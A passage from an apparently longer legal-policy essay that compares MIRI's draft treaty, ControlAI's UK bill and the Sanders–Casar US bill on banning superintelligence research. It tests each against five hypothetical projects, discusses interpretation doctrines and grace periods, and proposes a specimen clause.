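The treaty deals more directly with projects divided between countries. Countries may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, among other things. Scher and colleagues chose this list of verbs to stop a company in one country from evading the ban by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Under the treaty, each government would be responsible for the part of the project on its own territory.

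### Notes that describe a wider ban

The notes to Article VIII don't match its text. According to the notes, the draft restricts research "if it advances AI capabilities or performance", and the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". The article requires a material advance, but the notes set almost no threshold, so project A is clearly illegal under them.

The article already applies its general test to "other artificial intelligence paradigms", whereas the notes only leave open the possibility of restricting them if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. The technical body might therefore need to make a further decision before any restriction applied to Project B, the general problem solver without neural networks.

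If governments adopted the treaty as written, the article would take precedence over the research institute's notes. The Vienna Convention lets courts consult the negotiating record only to confirm a treaty's ordinary meaning, or to determine its meaning when the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The notes aren't part of that record unless the negotiators add them. Governments could also adopt the notes as an agreed commentary, which would give the notes much more weight.

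Because "materially" is vague, an official who had read the notes could still classify every efficiency gain as restricted, or propose changing the definition to match. This illustrates the objection that such treaties leave a committee to decide what is illegal. Scher and colleagues say elsewhere that they want the restrictions to be narrow and to do little damage outside AI, so they may have written the notes less carefully than the article. Negotiators would still need to choose between the two versions, because they differ on whether most routine work on training methods is restricted.

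### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the *UK ASI Draft Bill* with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. British MPs can introduce a bill before Parliament prints its text, so the official version may differ from ControlAI's draft. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives a definition of superintelligence nearly identical to the draft's.

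ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. It means an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. A developer can't safely test for that, so the draft also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

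- Resources are measurable inputs, starting with computing power.
- Skills are capabilities of an AI system that suggest it is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.
- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The only one the draft names is automated AI research.

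The home secretary could require chip and cloud suppliers to record who uses their computing power and, as far as they know, why. She would also have to prescribe precautions for AI developers, such as filtering hacking material out of training data. She could order someone to stop work if she reasonably believed that they were breaking the law and that the work risked contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction could also halt lawful work for up to six months at a time if a model's skills were becoming a danger to national security.

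A person commits the main offense by intentionally doing work "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" superintelligence, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intentional work on automating AI research is a separate offense with the same maximum penalties.

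Several provisions make relabeling less useful. A defendant charged with the intentional offense can't use as a defense that the work was meant to "produce benefits of any kind" or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A team that intended to help build superintelligence couldn't defend its work by pointing to the energy it saved. The prosecution would still have to prove that intention, and project A's team might not have it.

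The rule on automated research could be evaded, however, because it applies only to AI systems with "material autonomy", and a system doesn't have this if a person approves its goals and methods before each material stage. A laboratory could let AI agents do nearly everything while an employee clicked "approve" every few hours. The draft's section on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the section on automated research has no such words, and a defense lawyer would argue that Parliament left them out deliberately.

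On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government said it would not support the ban but was considering narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives November 13 as the date of the second reading, when MPs first debate a bill, and predicts little progress after that. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

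### The American bill

Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introducing it on September 23.

Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary covers any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the September 23 release, which describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

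A system that equals people without surpassing them meets the earlier definition but not the later one. "Most domains" is also harder to satisfy than "a broad range of domains or tasks". Leading models already match people on a wide range of written tests, so under the earlier wording a prosecutor could at least argue that some existing models were illegal.

The September 3 wording about easy modification, which is missing from the later description, could have had the odd effect of letting new research bring existing models under the ban. Suppose the interpretability study in project D showed developers how to make an existing model much stronger in an afternoon. Everyone who had that model might then possess a banned system, though they had done nothing new, while the researchers who published the study might have broken no law.

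The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In their summaries, the sponsors don't say how powerful a system must be to count as advanced. This threshold matters more for research than the definition of superintelligence, because a low one could stop many experiments with language models, while a high one would affect only the largest companies.

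According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input. In the September 23 release, he said the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". This resembles the British rule on automated research, but Casar describes what AI systems can do, while the British offense concerns what researchers are trying to achieve.

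The bill would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. Individuals could face prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as dissolving the company and canceling its charter.

One possible answer to relabeling is to make circumvention itself an offense, as American banking law does. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a federal crime to split up a transaction to avoid the report, even though each smaller transaction is legal on its own. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

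A similar rule for AI could cover a laboratory that picks a method because the ban omits it. The rule would work best with a numerical limit, such as one on compute, where anyone can see that a company has split one training run into two. If the definition were vague, the rule could punish careful compliance, because a researcher who gets legal advice and stays just inside the probable line behaves much like someone trying to circumvent the law.

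The bill has little chance in the present Congress. Republicans control both chambers, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Casar and Sanders want Democrats to make the bill a priority if the party wins the November midterms.

### The five projects under the three texts

The entries for the American bill follow the sponsors' summaries.

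| Project | MIRI's Article VIII | ControlAI's British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheaper training presented as energy saving | Unclear, because the saving may not be "dramatic" | Probably legal if people do the research | Legal unless it counts as advanced AI development |
| B: general problem solver without neural networks | Restricted if it would materially advance toward superintelligence | Probably legal until the risk is substantial | Legal until the system counts as advanced |
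| C: optimizer from a hospital | Scan reader legal, optimizer restricted if the gain is large | Legal, with a small risk from later uses | Legal |
| D: interpretability study | Study probably legal, major later uses restricted | Study legal, some later uses illegal | Study legal, use in advanced models paused |
| E: students re-running a 2024 method | Legal | Legal if they take the required precautions | Legal |

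None of the texts clearly prohibits project A, the simplest case of relabeling. Article VIII comes closest, but it covers less than it could, to avoid policing ordinary engineering. Under the British draft, the project could count as automated AI research if AI agents designed and tested the cheaper training method without a person approving each stage.

Project B is legal at first under both bills because they apply mainly to the system, which may never work. A prosecutor could try the purpose test in the British draft, but the company wants a program that solves problems and would deny planning one that could overpower the army. Article VIII names other paradigms, but applying it requires someone to predict that the project would succeed.

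The British draft could expose the hospital in project C to prosecution if another company used its optimizer to train a model that is much better at hacking. The draft presumes a substantial risk if a person's activities are "materially connected with" such an improvement. The hospital would probably be acquitted, because the prosecutor must also show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. Its defence would be weaker if it had heard about the company's plans.

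Even the students in project E might have duties in Britain, because the draft's precautions apply to anyone "developing AI systems" and the students are training one. The rules would have to be proportionate to the risk, so a small project might only need a standard filter on its training data. Ignoring the precautions without a reasonable excuse would be an offense.

### Whether the list limits the general words

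In legal drafting, "means" usually introduces a complete definition and "includes" introduces examples. The US Supreme Court treated "including" this way in *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber Co.* (1941). Article VIII uses "includes", and the British draft uses the more explicit "include, but are not limited to". A research project can therefore fall under either text without matching a listed example.

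Examples can still narrow a general clause. Under the principle *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", courts read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those on it. The statute in *McBoyle* listed cars, trucks and motorcycles before its general words about self-propelled vehicles, and that list helped Justice Holmes conclude that the statute didn't cover airplanes.

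In the more recent case of *Yates v. United States* (2015), a federal inspector found that a fisherman had caught undersized grouper, and the fisherman had his crew throw the fish overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because, although a fish is a tangible object, the neighboring words suggested objects that people use to record or preserve information.

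Now consider an AI ban with the general words at the end:

> No person shall conduct research on new optimizers, new neural network designs, or any other method of making general-purpose AI more capable.

Both listed items concern neural networks. The company in project B could argue that "any other method" means any other method of that kind, and that its logic program is therefore lawful. If the court agreed, the general words would not cover the case they were meant for. In a criminal trial, the rule of lenity would support the company.

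Drafters can reduce this risk by putting the general test first, as Article VIII does, because the principle traditionally applies to general words that follow a list. They can also include examples that have little in common. Article VIII lists training methods and chip factories, which are so different that a judge would struggle to name a category that covers both. Adding "but not limited to" is less reliable, since American courts disagree about whether it displaces the principle. The clearest solution is to state that the ban covers research whether or not it resembles the examples.

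### When an exception meets a general ban

Suppose a statute permits "medical imaging research" and also bans "research likely to make general-purpose AI more capable", without saying which provision prevails. The optimizer in project C falls under both. Courts often resolve such conflicts by applying the more specific provision, on the theory that the legislature wrote it with that case in mind. The medical imaging provision would probably prevail, and a company could then hide much of its general research in a medical imaging department.

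Drafters can specify which clause prevails in a few words. "Notwithstanding any other provision" makes a clause prevail over the others, and "subject to section 4" makes it yield to section 4. But if the general ban always prevails, the exception doesn't protect the hospital when it needs protection. Article VIII has this problem because its exemption stops applying once research advances general capabilities far enough.

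A better solution is to separate the research from what people do with the result. The law could let the hospital build and use its scan reader, but forbid it to pass the optimizer to language-model companies. That would not solve the problem of publication, but the doctors could keep working.

It also matters who must prove that an exception applies. The British draft gives individuals a defense if they "show" all three of these things: that they did not intend to contribute to an offense, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. British courts have sometimes interpreted such wording to mean that the defendant only has to raise some evidence for the defense, which the prosecution must then disprove. They did so for a drug offense in *R v Lambert* (2001), partly because the maximum sentence was life imprisonment. Defendants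 could make the same argument about an AI offense with that maximum sentence.

Lawmakers can also ban research broadly and let officials decide what to permit. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, restricted all data on making atomic weapons unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it was safe. This approach avoids disputes about whether an exception covers a project, because everything stays restricted until officials release it. In a field as large as AI, officials would soon have a long queue of research to review.

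### When the rules change during a project

When officials amend a list partway through a project, the US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both protect researchers from punishment for work they did lawfully before the change, but neither gives them a right to finish the project.

For its main offenses, the British draft treats each day of an illegal activity as a separate offense, so a new ban can apply to work already under way. For example, Parliament might approve a rule on March 1 that adds the design of new optimizers to the banned accelerants. A team halfway through a six-month experiment on such a design would have done nothing wrong up to then, but its members would commit an offense if they knowingly continued the next day. The draft sets no general grace period.

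A similar question arises with publication, because Article VIII requires countries to stop people from publishing prohibited research. If the technical body prohibits a topic after a team has finished a paper on it, the team can no longer lawfully publish the paper, even though its experiments were lawful. The article doesn't mention unfinished work or unpublished results, so the technical body would have to address both in its amendments.

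A small mistake in ControlAI's draft shows how much the amendment procedure matters. British ministers can make some regulations only after both Houses of Parliament approve them, while others take effect unless one House objects. The draft is evidently meant to require approval for new accelerants, because adding one makes a whole field of research criminal. But the provision refers to the wrong subsection, so read literally, it lets the minister add accelerants without a vote. British courts can correct obvious drafting errors, though they are more reluctant to do so in criminal statutes, and Parliament would probably fix this one first.

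A grace period would protect ordinary researchers but also give others time to finish dangerous work, much as a delay to the US chip rules would have helped buyers stockpile chips. One compromise is to give existing projects time to stop, but let the regulator order a particular project to stop immediately in urgent cases. Under the British draft, refusing to obey an emergency direction carries up to two years in prison, compared with the life sentence for the main offense.

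### A combined specimen clause

The following clause is short enough for a statute and tries to deal with these problems:

One mixed design combines a general prohibition, a schedule of listed methods and a set of exemptions. It prohibits research whose purpose is to make general-purpose AI more capable or to reduce the computation needed to train it, as well as research that the person knows is likely to do so. New research on a method in the schedule counts as likely to do so, but the prohibition also applies to other research, whether or not it resembles anything in the schedule. Medical research, research that only explains how AI models behave, and the repetition of published experiments are lawful. However, no one may share a new method from such research, or use it for general-purpose AI, knowing that it has either of the prohibited effects. The regulator may amend the schedule, and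 an amendment applies to existing projects after 60 days, or immediately to a project that has received written notice.

| Words | What they do |
|---|---|
| "with the purpose of" | Purpose test, for projects that may never succeed |
| "knowing that the research is likely to do so" | Effects test with a knowledge standard |
| First sentence of (2) | Negative list, which settles the likely effect of known methods |
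| "whether or not it resembles" | Stops a court from limiting the ban to research like the listed examples |
| First sentence of (3) | Carve-out |
| Second sentence of (3) | Makes a narrower rule on sharing and use prevail over the carve-out |
| "after 60 days, or immediately" | Grace period, with an "is informed" notice for urgent cases |

Project A is illegal because the team knows that its method reduces computation. Project B is illegal from the first day because of its purpose. The hospital in project C can build and use its scan reader, but it can't share the optimizer once it realizes what the optimizer can do. The interpretability study in project D is lawful unless it contains a new training method, and developers can't use the study to train stronger models if that use counts as research. The students in project E can repeat their experiment without asking anybody.

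The clause sets no minimum effect, so an engineer breaks the law if she fixes a bug knowing that the fix will make training use even 1% less compute. Adding "materially" would protect her, but it would also again allow the sixteen small savings that together defeat a compute cap. A minimum percentage would be no easier to apply to a proposal here than in a negative list.

The exception for research that "only explains" is the easiest part to abuse. A team could explain in full detail why one training method works better than another and let readers conclude that they should use the better one. A strict regulator could treat that explanation as a method, but this would again discourage interpretability researchers from publishing.
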